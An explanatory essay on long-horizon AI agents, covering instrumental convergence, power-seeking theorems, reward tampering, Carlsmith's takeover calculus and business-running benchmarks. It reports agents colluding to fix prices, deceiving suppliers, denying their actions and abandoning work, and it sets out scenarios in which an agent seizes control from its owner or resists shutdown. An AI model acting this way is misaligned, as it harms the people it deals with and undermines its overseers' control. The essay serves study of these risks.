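Critics complained that the paper's measure has little to do with coherence in the ordinary sense. For example, a model that gives the same wrong answer to every question scores as perfectly coherent. One co-author agreed that the word had caused confusion and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" instead. In their revised summary, Hägele and colleagues specify that incoherence refers only to errors and describe its relationship with model intelligence as inconsistent.

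For a long-term planner, the most important distinction is between acting consistently across runs and sticking to a plan within one run. Suppose the shop agent builds its business on cold drinks in one run and on hot food in another, and follows each plan for the whole year. One plan makes slightly too little money and the other far too little. The measure counts the difference between the two results as incoherence, although the agent never abandoned a plan. It would also score an agent as coherent if that agent dropped its plan every March in exactly the same way.

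Other objections concern the cause of the pattern. The comparison within questions was meant to rule out difficulty as the explanation, but other properties of the question could still explain it. A short argument may be able to support only one or two of the possible answers, while longer arguments could support any of them. Long runs would then end in more varied errors even if longer reasoning didn't make the model less steady. Hägele and colleagues say they did not investigate the mechanism. Their result is good evidence that long reasoning and erratic errors occur together in those models, but weaker evidence that one causes the other.

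Extrapolating from these models to a superintelligent one is also a large leap. Sohl-Dickstein defended doing so because trends measured in small AI systems have often continued in much larger ones, and he trusts such trends more than thought experiments. Critics answered that a dangerous system might make so few mistakes of any kind that the split between bias and variance would hardly matter.

Some of them also argued that long tasks require coherence, because a system can't complete a months-long project if it keeps changing what it is trying to do. AI companies are working hard to build systems that can complete such projects. Sohl-Dickstein replied that the companies are training their systems to make fewer errors, and that this doesn't particularly push the remaining errors toward being steady or erratic.

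Both of these claims could be true. The coherence a long project needs may also come from the system around a model, including its notes, its checks and the people who supervise it. A shop agent that would choose a different strategy each time somebody asked could still follow one for a year if it wrote that strategy down in January and had to check every large purchase against it.

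## What a long-term planner would choose to do

Long plans run into much the same obstacles whatever their goals. The agent knows too little at the start, things go wrong along the way, some decisions can't be reversed, and other people have to cooperate. Each obstacle gives a planner a reason to act in certain ways, and in the shop, a sensible owner would do most of these things anyway.

### Actions that follow from planning

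Information is worth more in a long plan because the agent can use it for longer. Suppose a caterer offers the shop a one-year contract for hot food, with no way to cancel. The shop is equally likely to make $4,000 or lose $3,000 over the year, so the contract's expected value is $500. If the agent could find out beforehand which would happen, it would sign only in the good case, and the expected value would rise to 0.5 × $4,000 = $2,000. The information is therefore worth up to $1,500. For a one-month contract with a twelfth of the gains and losses, it would be worth at most $125.

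A trial is a way to get information by acting. A two-week trial of selling hot food from a borrowed counter might cost the shop $400. That could be worth paying before signing a one-year contract, but not before signing a one-month one.

Reserves protect the agent against events it can't predict. Suppose a shop with no savings has a 5 per cent chance each month of getting a $2,000 repair bill that would close it. An agent that cared only about this month might take the risk. Over a year, the chance of at least one such bill is 46 per cent (1 − 0.95¹²).

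The agent has a reason to keep its options open when it expects to know more later. In the earlier example, the right to return a hired fridge was worth $60. Committing gives up options, but it makes sense when it changes what other people do. A supplier may cut its prices in return for a year of guaranteed orders, and a good cashier may refuse a job that could end next week. The agent also has to delegate, since it can't lift boxes. Delegating is worthwhile when the work is worth more than the wages plus the cost of checking it.

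Finally, the agent usually has a reason to keep running. If the owner switches it off in June, perhaps nobody will carry out its plans for the autumn. But if the owner meant to replace it with a better agent that had the same goal, the shop would make more money, and a planner that cared only about the shop's profit would have a reason to help with the handover.

The same actions appear in a very different project, such as a five-year programme to breed wheat that resists a new fungus.

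| Action | In the shop | In the wheat programme |
|---|---|---|
| Gather information | Ask the landlord about a rival | Collect samples of the fungus from many farms |
| Run trials | Sell hot food for two weeks | Test seedlings in a greenhouse before using fields |
| Build reserves | Keep two months' rent in the bank | Store spare seed and leave part of the grant unspent |
| Keep options open | Get a break clause in the lease | Develop several varieties until year three |
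| Make commitments | Guarantee a supplier a year's orders | Give the field staff five-year contracts |
| Delegate | Hire a cashier | Pay another laboratory to sequence the genes |
| Stay in operation | Persuade the owner to renew the agent's subscription | Win a renewal of the grant in year three |

An agent running the wheat programme would probably spend more on parallel trials than the shop agent would. The shop gets new sales figures every evening, but a field of wheat gives one result per harvest, so the programme can't try its ideas one after another. If each variety has an independent 30 per cent chance of working, developing three at once raises the chance that at least one works from 30 to 66 per cent.

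### Instrumental convergence

Steve Omohundro in 2008, and later the philosopher Nick Bostrom, extended this kind of reasoning to argue that an advanced agent would probably try to survive, keep its present goals, improve itself and acquire resources, whatever it ultimately wanted. These are instrumental goals, which an agent pursues because they help it achieve other goals. The claim that very different agents would share them is called the instrumental convergence thesis.

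Bostrom combined this claim with a second one, that an agent can be highly intelligent and have almost any final goal. He concluded that even an agent that wanted only to calculate the digits of pi would often have a reason to acquire unlimited resources and remove possible threats. People could be such a threat, and they are also made of matter the agent could use.

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) formalizes part of this argument mathematically. Rohin Shah, who co-wrote the paper, had argued that consistent preferences alone don't make an agent goal-directed.

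A small decision tree shows how their result works. Suppose the shop agent must decide in January whether to close the shop. Closing leads to one end state, while staying open leaves three possible: selling the business later, continuing to run it as it is, or opening a second branch. We know nothing about what the agent wants, so we draw a value for each of the four end states at random, independently and from the same distribution. Each is then equally likely to be the best, so staying open is the better choice three times in four.

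The result doesn't depend on the particular distribution. Suppose an agent values closing at 10, expanding at 7, selling at 4 and carrying on at 2, so it closes. An agent with the values of closing and expanding swapped would stay open. Of the 24 ways to assign those four numbers to the four end states, 6 lead the agent to close and 18 lead it to stay open. Turner and colleagues proved a general version, which is roughly that if one action leads to a copy of everything a second action leads to, and perhaps more, then the first action is best under at least as many rearrangements of any set of values as the second.

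"Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" defines an agent's power in a situation as the value of the best future it can reach from there, averaged over many possible goals. Suppose an agent can either commit to one end state or keep three within reach, and each end state's value is drawn independently and evenly between 0 and 1. The single end state has an average value of 1/2, while the best of the three averages 3/4, so the agent has more power if it keeps the three within reach.

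The result depends on how far ahead the agent looks. With a discount factor of 0, the agent considers only the value of the very next situation, so closing is as likely to be best as staying open. The most widely applicable theorem is about agents that maximise their average reward over the very long run. Being shut down leads to no other state, so for most goals such an agent does better to avoid it. In the video game Pac-Man, for example, most ways of assigning rewards to situations make it best not to die straight away, even though most of them are nothing like the game's real scoring.

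Turner and colleagues acknowledge several limits. They assume that the agent sees its whole situation and chooses perfectly, which no agent running a real shop could do. They prove that many goals favour keeping options open, but developers don't pick goals at random. They also say that nobody yet understands formally when an agent that seeks power in this sense takes power away from others. An agent that keeps a shop open has more options, for example, but it hasn't necessarily taken power from anyone else.

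The action that gives more power also isn't always more likely to be the best one. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) gives an example in which one action leads to power of 3/4 and another to power of 2/3, yet the first is optimal only a third of the time. This can happen because power is an average, and an action that is usually slightly worse but occasionally much better can have the higher average.

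### Gallow's criticism

Even if something would be useful, it may not be worth pursuing. In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher Gallow points out that a billion dollars would help him with his aims, but he isn't likely to try to become a billionaire, because it would take time and he might fail. An agent that wants only to bring you milk from the shop as soon as possible has no reason to hoard resources first, since that would delay the milk. Gallow thinks Bostrom moves too quickly from claiming that resources and technology would be useful to claiming that an agent would probably seek them.

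Gallow tests the second claim by supposing, as Bostrom's argument suggests, that an agent's desires are a random draw from all possible desires. He lets the agent care about both the outcome and how it gets there. The pi calculator, for example, might not want to take time away from its calculations to gather resources. If the agent makes a single choice between two actions, random desires are equally likely to favour either, however much money or technology one of them brings.

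This is consistent with the three-in-four result, because an agent that keeps its shop open can choose again. Gallow finds the same effect, one of three biases that survive his criticism.

The bias towards later choices can lead an agent to risk its survival. In an artificial example from Gallow, an agent can take a safe exit, which ends the game, or play a round of Russian roulette. If it survives, it gets the same choice again. Many possible plans begin with playing and only one begins with the exit, so an agent with random desires that sticks to its plans will probably play.

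Another bias is towards actions that leave less to chance. Suppose two actions have certain results, and a third leads to a coin toss between two other outcomes. If the value of every outcome is drawn from the same normal distribution, the coin toss is the best choice only about 30 per cent of the time, because its value is the average of two draws, which is less often extreme than a single draw. Gallow doubts that this bias favours the actions on Bostrom's list. An agent can't easily predict what it will do after improving its own intelligence, so self-improvement may leave more to chance.

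The remaining bias is towards keeping one's present desires. Suppose an agent can either keep its desires and then choose between A and B, or change them so that it will choose A. Changing them leads to one outcome, while keeping them lets the agent choose whichever of two others it now prefers. If the three outcomes have independent random values, keeping its desires is better two times in three.

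Even this item is disputed. In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) argue that rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals. Once an agent drops a goal, it no longer has that goal, so it isn't failing to take the means to a goal it has. If the shop agent stopped caring about profit in June, it would not be failing its own aims by ignoring profit in July. This may be correct about rationality, but a long-term planner in the sense used by Cohen and his co-authors compares plans by how well it expects them to serve its present goal. In May, the shop agent would usually judge a plan that includes giving up on profit in June to be a bad way to make a profit.

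Gallow concludes that the surviving biases are some reason to worry, but don't show that catastrophe is the default outcome. That seems right as a reply to arguments that assume total ignorance of an agent's goals. In practice, we often know something about them. If an agent wants the shop to have as much money as possible, we can see that it has a reason to acquire money without a theorem about random desires. How far it would go depends on its other options and on what might happen if it failed.

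### When people control the reward

*Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) argues that an agent that learns what to do from rewards people provide can never tell whether its goal is what the reward is meant to indicate or the reward itself. The argument doesn't rely on random goals.

Suppose the owner of the shop rates the agent's work each evening by typing a score from 0 to 10 into a computer, based on how well the shop did that day. After six months, the agent has two explanations for its high scores. They may come from good trading or from the number in the computer. Every day so far fits both explanations, because the owner always typed a number that matched the day's trade. The agent could test which is right by typing in a higher number, and it would then receive the higher score.

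The experiment can be worth making even if the agent thinks it will probably fail. Say the agent averages 6 points a day, has 300 days left, and would lose at most one day's points by trying. If changing the number works, it gains 4 points a day for the other 299 days, or 1,196 points. At a probability of only 1 per cent, the expected gain is about 12 points for a cost of 6. If it had only ten days left, the possible gain would be 36 points, and the agent would need to put the probability at about 17 per cent or more. (These sums leave out the chance that the owner notices and punishes it.)

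On the Center for AI Policy podcast, Cohen listed the assumptions behind the full argument. The agent must be at least as good as people at thinking of explanations for what it observes. It must gather information when the benefit outweighs the downside. It must not rule out in advance that interfering with its reward would bring a high reward, and it must be able to test this without giving up much. It must also be possible for the agent to take control.

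Once such an agent had set its reward to the maximum, the main remaining risk to it would be someone correcting the reward or switching the agent off. It could never eliminate that risk, but it could always reduce it further by using more resources. Cohen therefore concludes that a sufficiently advanced agent of this type would probably take over human infrastructure and, as a side effect, cause human extinction. Cohen and colleagues add in *Science* that withholding reward from such a system gives it a strong incentive to take people out of the loop if it can, and that long-term planning agents in general have an incentive to deceive people and resist control.

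*Existential risks from AI?* (2024), a blog post responding to the *Science* article, objects that the argument misdescribes reinforcement learning. In psychology, a reward can simply be something that makes the preceding response more likely in future, even if the animal or machine doesn't want rewards or plan to get them. On this view, training could teach the shop agent good habits of ordering and pricing without giving it the aim of getting a high score.

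The objection is correct that training with rewards doesn't have to produce an agent that seeks reward. But the argument is about agents that explicitly predict their future rewards and choose whatever brings the most, and the objection doesn't affect those. The disagreement is over which sort of agent developers will end up with. Cohen expects agents that search openly for whatever brings reward to do better in a complicated world. According to the blog post, they would do no better at their assigned tasks, and perhaps worse, because searching for other sources of reward could distract them.

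Neither includes evidence from trained systems, and Cohen said that he was making no claim about which agents people are likely to build. In 2024 he called the language models of the time reinforcement learners, "just not very strong ones", because most of their ability came from imitating human text. The argument should therefore worry us more as companies rely more on training by reward over long tasks.

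Cohen sees imitation as safer. An agent that copies what a human shopkeeper would do may need great intelligence to do it well, but its actions will serve any goal only about as well as the shopkeeper's would. He is less hopeful about using a chain of AI overseers, each checking a slightly more capable system. If the overseers also seek reward, a system that gains control of the rewards can offer them more than people can. Cohen and colleagues discuss other remedies, including shorter concern horizons and aversion to risk, but have reservations about all of them.

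### Comparing a power-seeking option with an ordinary one

An agent with an incentive to seize control may still decide against it. Carlsmith compares the agent's best option for seeking power in ways its makers did not intend with its best option for carrying on normally. His example is an employee who could hack into her company's payment system. She thinks she has a 50% chance of getting away with about $10 million, but she would then have to leave the country and live under another name. Whether the theft is rational also depends on how much she likes her present life, how much she minds lying and stealing, and how bad it would be to get caught.

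We can write the comparison as a formula. Seeking power is the better option for the agent if

p × (V − I) + (1 − p) × F > S

where p is the chance of success, V is the value to the agent of the power it would gain, I is how much it objects to what it must do to get there, F is the value of trying and failing, and S is the value of its best ordinary option.

Suppose the shop agent could take over the business and shut out its owner. Let V be 100, I be 10, F be 0 and S be 60. With a 50 per cent chance of success, the attempt is worth 45, which is less than S, so the agent keeps running the shop as its owner wants. With a 90 per cent chance, the attempt is worth 81, so the agent makes it, even though its goals haven't changed. The chance of success at which the attempt becomes worthwhile depends on the other numbers.

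| Case | Chance of success at which the attempt breaks even |
|---|---|
| The numbers above | 67% |
| A better ordinary option (S = 80) | 89% |
| A costly failure (F = −100) | 84% |
| Both of these changes | 95% |
| A stronger objection to the means (I = 45) | None, since even certain success is worth only 55 |

According to Carlsmith, the classic arguments about superintelligence simplify this comparison by assuming that the AI could take over the world very easily and in many ways. Then p is close to 1, and how bad failure would be hardly matters. The AI's objections to particular methods also matter less, because it can probably find a method it doesn't object to. With p at 1 and I at 0, the attempt is worth 100, and the agent prefers it even to an ordinary option worth 99. A very weak form of instrumental convergence is then enough to lead the agent to make the attempt. Without the assumption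 of an easy takeover, the usefulness of power doesn't settle what the agent will do.

The agent also has to think of the power-seeking plan before choosing it, and its search may never include that plan. Carlsmith expects capable planners to understand such options by default, because companies want systems that search widely for creative ways to get things done.

The comparison suggests two ways to make an agent safer. Its makers can shape its motivations, for instance by giving it a strong objection to deceiving people, or limit its options, for instance by requiring a person to approve large payments. Carlsmith thinks safety research has paid too much attention to extreme versions of each and too little to combining them. Societies combine the two to reduce crime, by making it difficult and by teaching children that it is wrong.

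The p in the formula is the agent's own estimate of its chance of success. An agent that wrongly put its chances at 90 per cent would still make the attempt, and a failed attempt could do a lot of damage. Barak and Edelman's argument bears on the true chance of success, since they doubt that long-range planning gives an AI much of an advantage over people with good tools. The formula is also a guide only to agents that weigh their options in roughly this way.

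Carlsmith isn't sure that the first superintelligent AI could take over alone. Slightly weaker AI systems would already exist, and people could use them to improve security and watch the new one. But he finds a takeover by a single AI "disturbingly plausible" if progress is very fast. The AI systems used for protection might also cooperate with the one they are supposed to watch, or each stop following instructions independently. Copies of one model may share goals, and different models may share faults if companies train them in similar ways.

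### Three ways agents could replace human decisions

*Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress*, by Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, lists an irreversible loss of human control over autonomous AI among the risks of advanced systems. This could happen if an agent took control by force or deception. People could also hand important decisions over to agents, or stop making those decisions because competitors who use agents drive them out of business. These routes require quite different things of the agent.

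Handing over decisions requires the least of the agent, which only has to be good, cheap and trusted enough that people prefer its decisions to making their own. Suppose the shop's owner lets the agent order stock in January, set prices in March and hire staff in June. By December she may no longer know the suppliers or understand the prices. This can happen even if the agent doesn't want power, plan years ahead or forecast better than she does. She can still take the decisions back as long as she controls the bank account and somebody knows how to run a shop, but this gets harder as people lose those skills.

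Competition would replace human decisions only if shops run by agents had a lasting advantage, such as lower costs or longer opening hours, and the law and customers allowed them to use it. Owners might then have to choose between using an agent and closing, even if they would all prefer to keep making the decisions. The speed of the change would depend heavily on the size of the advantage. If shops run by agents started with 10 per cent of all sales, and their sales grew 5 per cent a year faster than those of shops run by people, their share would take about 45 years to reach half. If the difference in growth were 20 per cent, it would take about 12 years. The agents would also have to do the whole job well, including the parts that depend on knowing the neighbourhood, or people would keep doing the parts that agents did badly.

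A takeover requires much more. The agent must plan, keep to its plans and care about results far enough ahead to use the power it gains. It must think of seizing control and judge this better than carrying on normally. It also needs the ability and access to succeed, and must then stop people and other AI systems from reversing the result. Removing any one of these conditions could prevent a takeover, but would not necessarily prevent the other two routes. An agent that has no interest in power, or that plans only a week ahead, could still end up making nearly all of a shop's decisions.

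One route can also lead to another. An owner under pressure from competitors may give her agent control of the bank account because checking every payment takes too long. If this raises the agent's chance of a successful takeover from 50 to 90 per cent, seizing control becomes its better option under the first set of numbers above, even though its goals have not changed.

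## What AI agents have done when left to run a business or a large project

Since 2025, researchers have put AI agents in charge of businesses similar to the imaginary shop in the earlier examples. Most were simulations, but a few had real goods and customers. The agents have improved quickly, though they still fail in ways that a shop owner would not expect from a new employee.

### The first vending machine test

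In *Vending-Bench*, Backlund and Petersson (2025) gave language models a simulated vending machine to run. The two had founded Andon Labs, which tests AI agents by having them run businesses. Each agent started with $500 and paid a $2 daily fee. It had to find wholesalers, order stock by email, set prices and collect the cash. A second AI stood in for a human worker and filled the machine on request. A run lasted up to 2,000 messages, but ended early if the agent failed to pay the fee for ten days in a row.

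None of these jobs is difficult, so the test mainly measured whether an agent could keep doing them. Backlund and Petersson ran each model five times, and one person tried the same task for five hours.

| Operator | Average final net worth | Worst run |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $2,218 | $476 |
| o3-mini | $907 | $369 |
| One person (single run) | $844 | $844 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | $594 | $439 |
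| GPT-4o | $335 | $266 |

These models are all long out of date. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the best average, but it increased its net worth in only three of its five runs, and in the worst it sold nothing. There was only one human run, so we can't tell how much a person's results would vary, though the participant thought bankruptcy very unlikely however many times they tried.

Most failures began when the agent wrongly assumed that a delivery had arrived. After ordering stock, it received an email with an expected delivery date. On the morning of that date, it told its assistant to load the goods into the machine. Sometimes the delivery came later in the day, so the assistant reported an error. A person would probably have checked again in the afternoon, but the agents often treated the error as a crisis.

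In the shortest Claude 3.5 Sonnet run, the agent decided that the business had failed and announced its closure. When the $2 fee kept leaving its account, it tried to report a financial crime to the FBI, then refused to do any more work. An o3-mini agent made the same mistake about a delivery. It later began describing its actions instead of using the tools to perform them, and achieved nothing for about 1,300 messages. A few agents recovered. One based on Gemini 2.0 Flash declared its business a failure. More than 800 messages later, it noticed from the date on an email that its goods had arrived, and it sold some of them.

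The agents could see only the last 30,000 tokens (words or parts of words) of their history, but this limit may not explain why they failed. Backlund and Petersson compared the day this window filled up with the day sales stopped, and found a correlation of only 0.167 across nine models. On average, Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept selling for 51 days after its window was full, while Claude 3.5 Haiku stopped 24 days before. This is weak evidence, because with only nine models the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.75. But GPT-4o mini also did worse when it could see more of its history, and some errors, such as misreading a delivery date, can happen without the agent forgetting anything.

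### A full year with suppliers that cheat

Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, the second version of the test, keeps the $500 and the daily fee but lasts a full simulated year. The score is the agent's bank balance at the end. An agent that did nothing would run out of money after 250 days. Some suppliers quote unreasonable prices, or agree to one thing and deliver another. Deliveries arrive late, reliable suppliers go out of business, and customers demand refunds. The agent has to compare offers and bargain to find out which suppliers are honest and the lowest price each will accept.

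GPT-6 Astra topped the leaderboard in late September 2026. The scores below include those of three newer models, as reported in Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026).

| Model | Average final balance | Share of $63,000 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | 25% |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | 23% |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | 18% |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | 17% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | 15% |

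The $63,000 is Andon Labs' calculated estimate of a good result, not a score from a run of the simulation. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes it as what a strong human strategy could reach. Andon Labs started from the most profitable product that models had found in the first runs, a family-size bag of Doritos. It assumed that a good player could negotiate half price from suppliers and use the first 60 days of sales to work out the best way to stock the machine. This gave $206 a day for the remaining 302 days or so.

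Today's best agents may already beat most people's first attempt, while falling well short of what an expert could do. The person in the first test made $344 in 67 simulated days, which would come to about $1,900 over a year. The comparison is rough because the two versions of the test differ and that person was still learning.

Andon Labs finds that the best models keep using their tools at a steady rate all year and get good prices from suppliers. In the 2025 test, every model became much less active after about 120 days. The record score has risen by about $822 a month. At that rate it would take nearly five years to reach $63,000, though there is no particular reason to expect progress to be linear.

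Small differences on the leaderboard mean little. Claude Opus 5 is $245 ahead of Opus 4.7, but the margin of error on each score is more than $1,000. *E-Commerce Bench* (2026), a similar test of online selling, points out that some of this noise comes from the language models that write the suppliers' replies. Two equally good agents may therefore face suppliers that respond differently.

### Competing agents and price-fixing

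In Vending-Bench Arena, several agents run vending machines at the same location. They can email and trade with each other, but each has its own score. They all earn more per sale if they keep prices high, but any one of them can win customers by charging a little less than the rest.

Claude Opus 4.6 organised a cartel, according to Futurism, and the price of bottled water rose to $3. It also sent its competitors to expensive suppliers and denied doing so several simulated months later. Agreements between agents didn't always last. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports on a game in which GPT-5.6 Sol suggested a minimum price to its two rivals and soon sold below it.

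Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that, in a separate set of business simulations, Claude Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. If the two models were equally likely to form cartels, a gap at least this large would appear by chance about one time in ten. Fable 5 also sent other agents about six times as many emails, which explains part of the difference.

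Opus 4.8 behaved better than its predecessors and earned less, according to Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026). Its honesty may have reduced its earnings, but the models differed in other ways too. In September's four games, GPT-6 Sol won three without colluding. But Andon Labs found that all three competitors deceived their suppliers: Opus 5.5 invented price histories, GPT-6 Sol kept goods it hadn't paid for, and Grok 4.7 adopted a written policy of hiding duplicate shipments.

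Under the instructions given to each agent, only its bank balance counts, and deceiving a supplier is one way to increase it. This fits the argument that agents adopt whatever means serve their goal. But the suppliers were language models in a simulation, and an agent that believed they were real people might have treated them differently.

### A simulated start-up

A bad price at a vending machine shows up in the next day's sales. *YC-Bench* (He, Jain and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on a business in which some mistakes take longer to notice. The agent runs a start-up for a simulated year, with $200,000 and eight employees. It chooses contracts, assigns staff to them and pays wages, which rise with every job the staff complete. Working repeatedly for one client builds trust, which can halve the work needed for that client's later jobs.

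About a third of the clients are dishonest. Their contracts pay well, but once the agent accepts one, the work grows to at least three times the stated amount. If the agent then misses the deadline, it loses the fee and pays a penalty equal to 35 per cent of it. The agent can identify these clients only from a pattern of failed jobs. It sees only the last 20 turns of its history, so it will forget the pattern unless it writes the clients' names in its permanent notes.

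He et al. ran 12 models three times each. Claude Opus 4.6 finished with $1.27 million on average and GLM-5 with $1.21 million, and GPT-5.4 also passed $1 million. Seven of the twelve ended with less than they started with. The top three models recognised the dishonest clients, mostly avoided them, and built trust with one or two others. In about two thirds of all runs, the agent never named a client to avoid in its notes.

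Some agents wrote down the right rule and then broke it. In one run, Claude Sonnet 4.6 noted on turn 7 that it should take one job at a time, and only if its staff could finish before the deadline. On turn 8 it accepted four jobs without inspecting them. Over the whole run it had about seven jobs going at once. The model went bankrupt in two of its three runs. Grok 4.20 recorded that its money was running out, but with six days of funds left, it accepted a job from a client whose jobs had failed every time. Even Opus 4.6 once took a job from a client it had blacklisted.

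These agents could work out a good policy but did not carry it out consistently. He et al. call the use of notes the strongest predictor of success, but this may partly reflect that better models take better notes. Sonnet 4.6 wrote notes more often than GLM-5 did but finished with less than a tenth as much money. Three of the four models tested did best when they could see 30 turns of their history, and all four got worse when they could see many more.

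*CEO-Bench* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026) extended the simulated start-up to 500 days. The strongest agents wrote programs to forecast customer losses and future cash under different scenarios. The models still had trouble combining long-range planning with gathering information and adapting to change.

### Selling online for a year

*MerchantBench* (Shi, Tao and colleagues, 2026) compared how agents and people ran a simulated online shop for a year. The shop sells products from 1688, a Chinese wholesale site owned by Alibaba, where many of the researchers work. The simulation uses records of 98,843 real products and the actual demand for each over a year. The shop starts with 2,000 yuan in cash and a deposit of 1,000 yuan, and can list up to 50 products at a time.

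The shop holds no stock. When a customer orders something, the shop pays the supplier immediately but gets the customer's money only after delivery. A growing business can therefore run short of cash even while every sale is profitable. Refunds and bad reviews come later still, so the agent has to connect them with an earlier decision.

Shi and colleagues tested eight models in two frameworks (software that connects a model to its tools). The agents in the table used Hermes, which adds tools for planning and memory.

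| Operator | Final net assets (yuan) | Orders | Profit margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three people (average) | 217,610 | 9,442 | 35% |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 59,460 | 1,929 | 47% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 52,930 | 3,251 | 40% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 35,560 | 1,808 | 40% |
| A program with simple fixed rules | 24,480 | 1,605 | 40% |

None of the three people had run an online shop before, yet they finished with nearly four times as much as the best agent. Their margins were lower, but they sold far more. Six of the 16 combinations of model and framework did worse than the fixed rules, which only removed products that had stopped selling or had supply problems and replaced them with others from a daily market report.

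Unlike most of the agents, the people kept working throughout the year. Qwen3.7-Max was active in 62 per cent of its decision periods in the first quarter and 37 per cent in the last. Persistence explains only part of the gap. In the simpler framework, GPT-5.6 Sol acted in almost every period and used its tools 7,257 times, not far short of the people's 8,311, but ended with only 40,890 yuan. The people also changed their methods. They tried more expensive products once they had the cash, and went back to cheaper ones when the results disappointed. Several agents sold products at much the same prices all year.

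Other agents acted on false beliefs, sometimes for months. In one run, Claude Opus 4.8 concluded that removing weak products would send more customers to the rest. The simulation sets demand for each product separately, so removing products only lost sales. The agent kept the idea in its memory and cut its range from 47 products on day 54 to three on day 322. A Qwen3.7-Max agent misremembered the last day as day 285 and stopped filling empty slots on day 282. It noticed the mistake only when the simulation continued past that day. An agent based on Kimi K2.6 decided on day 104 that its shop could not recover, and then did nothing in 355 of the remaining 523 decision periods.

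Results also varied widely between runs of the same agent. For Qwen3.7-Max, the standard deviation of final assets was 55 per cent of the average. With three runs per agent and three people, the exact size of the gap is uncertain, but it is probably too wide to be due to luck.

### Shops with real customers

In 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs put an agent in charge of a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office, in a trial called Project Vend. Unlike simulated customers, whose behavior follows a formula, the shop's real customers could make odd requests and lie. The agent, a version of Claude Sonnet 3.7 nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices and talked to customers over the office messaging system for about a month. Andon Labs' staff restocked the shelves. They also acted as the wholesaler, a fact hidden from the agent.

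Claudius was good at finding suppliers for unusual requests, but its net worth fell from about $1,000 to below $800. The steepest drop came after an employee asked for a metal cube as a joke, and Claudius bought a large number of them and sold them at a loss.

Claudius, the agent running the shop, charged $3 for a Coke Zero near a staff fridge where the same drink was free, and kept selling it after a customer pointed this out. When another customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that sold for about $15 online, Claudius said only that it would keep the request in mind. It also gave a 25 per cent discount to Anthropic employees, who made up nearly all its customers.

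In a second phase, which Anthropic reported on in December 2025, newer models ran shops in San Francisco, New York and London with better records of customers and costs, and most of the weekly losses stopped. One of the most useful changes was simply requiring Claudius to look up prices and delivery times before it promised anything. Anthropic also added a second agent as chief executive, but this helped less because that agent approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them.

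Even then, the agents could miss something that a person nearby knew. An employee proposed a contract to buy a large quantity of onions in January at a price fixed in advance. Both agents supported the idea until somebody mentioned a 1958 law that bans onion futures in the United States. At the Wall Street Journal, journalists persuaded the agent running a vending machine in their newsroom to give away its stock, partly by showing it forged documents from a board of directors, which it had no reliable way to check. The newspaper reported a loss of more than $1,000.

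By August 2025, Andon Labs had seven vending machines in offices, with total sales of more than $14,000, according to its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025). The agents made all the business decisions and could pay the company to do physical work. In 2026 the company moved on to larger premises. Its founders discuss a shop run by an agent called Luna and a café in Sweden in *Reality*, an episode of the Latent Space podcast. A café has to deal with food that spoils, which a machine selling crisps mostly avoids. Distill Intelligence, a news aggregator, reports that another of the company's agents, Mona, made sales of 44,000 Swedish kronor and lost money on one event it held for publicity. We can't tell from these sales figures whether any of the businesses made a profit.

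### The Bun port

Agents have done much better on some very large software projects. Jarred Sumner created Bun, a program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser. In July 2026, he described how one engineer and about 50 agent workflows had ported it in 11 days. Porting a program means rewriting it for another language or system without changing its behaviour.

The port covered 535,496 lines in 11 days, or nearly 49,000 a day. Reading it at one line a second would take about 149 hours, or more than 13 hours a day. The engineer therefore can't have checked most of it line by line, and the project must have relied heavily on agents and automatic checks.

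One explanation for the success is that nearly all the knowledge needed for a port is in one place. The old program determines what the new one should do, so an agent that isn't sure how some part behaves can read the code or run it. The agent doesn't have to learn relevant facts from customers, such as the free drinks that the office staff knew about.

But the port differed from the shops in other ways. An agent can run the old and new programs on the same input and compare the results, often within seconds, while a seller may not learn that a product is bad until a customer asks for a refund weeks later. Even a shop that kept all its information in one database would still have to wait. Mistakes in code are also usually easy to undo before release, and agents copying a program don't have to deal with people trying to cheat them.

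The work may not have needed much long-term planning either. A large program consists of many files, and if 50 workflows can each handle some of them, most of the job consists of shorter tasks done in parallel. The engineer could make the decisions that affected the whole project, whereas in the simulated businesses the agent had to make them. AI companies have also put great effort into training their models to write code, and the models available for a port in 2026 were much better than the one that sold metal cubes in 2025.

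Sumner isn't neutral, because Anthropic, which sells coding agents, bought Bun in December 2025. People also tend to write about ports that succeed, so we can't tell from one impressive account how often such projects fail.

The business tests give some reason to doubt that missing knowledge is the main problem. In MerchantBench, three beginners did far better than agents working in the same simulated market, though none of them could see the demand for each product. A customer told Claudius the fact it needed about the Coke Zero, but this didn't change what Claudius did. The onion contract and the forged papers are better examples of an agent going wrong because other people knew more than it did.

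Researchers could separate the two problems by running the same agents in MerchantBench twice, the second time with a file listing future demand for every product and the chance of refunds. If the agents then earned several times as much, their main difficulty would have been a lack of information. If they still let their stock run out and gave up on day 104, the difficulty would lie in the agents themselves.

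## Why knowledge spread among many people is hard for any planner to use

Researchers could write a file of future demand for MerchantBench because the simulation already contains the answers. Nobody could do this for a real shop, partly because its customers haven't decided what they will buy in November. Other information is held by people who haven't shared it with the shop. The council officer who schedules the roadworks may not know the shop exists, and the baker who supplies it may have told only his wife that he plans to retire. An agent could learn some of this by asking, but it would have to know whom to ask, and some people would have reasons not to answer truthfully.

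### Hayek's argument

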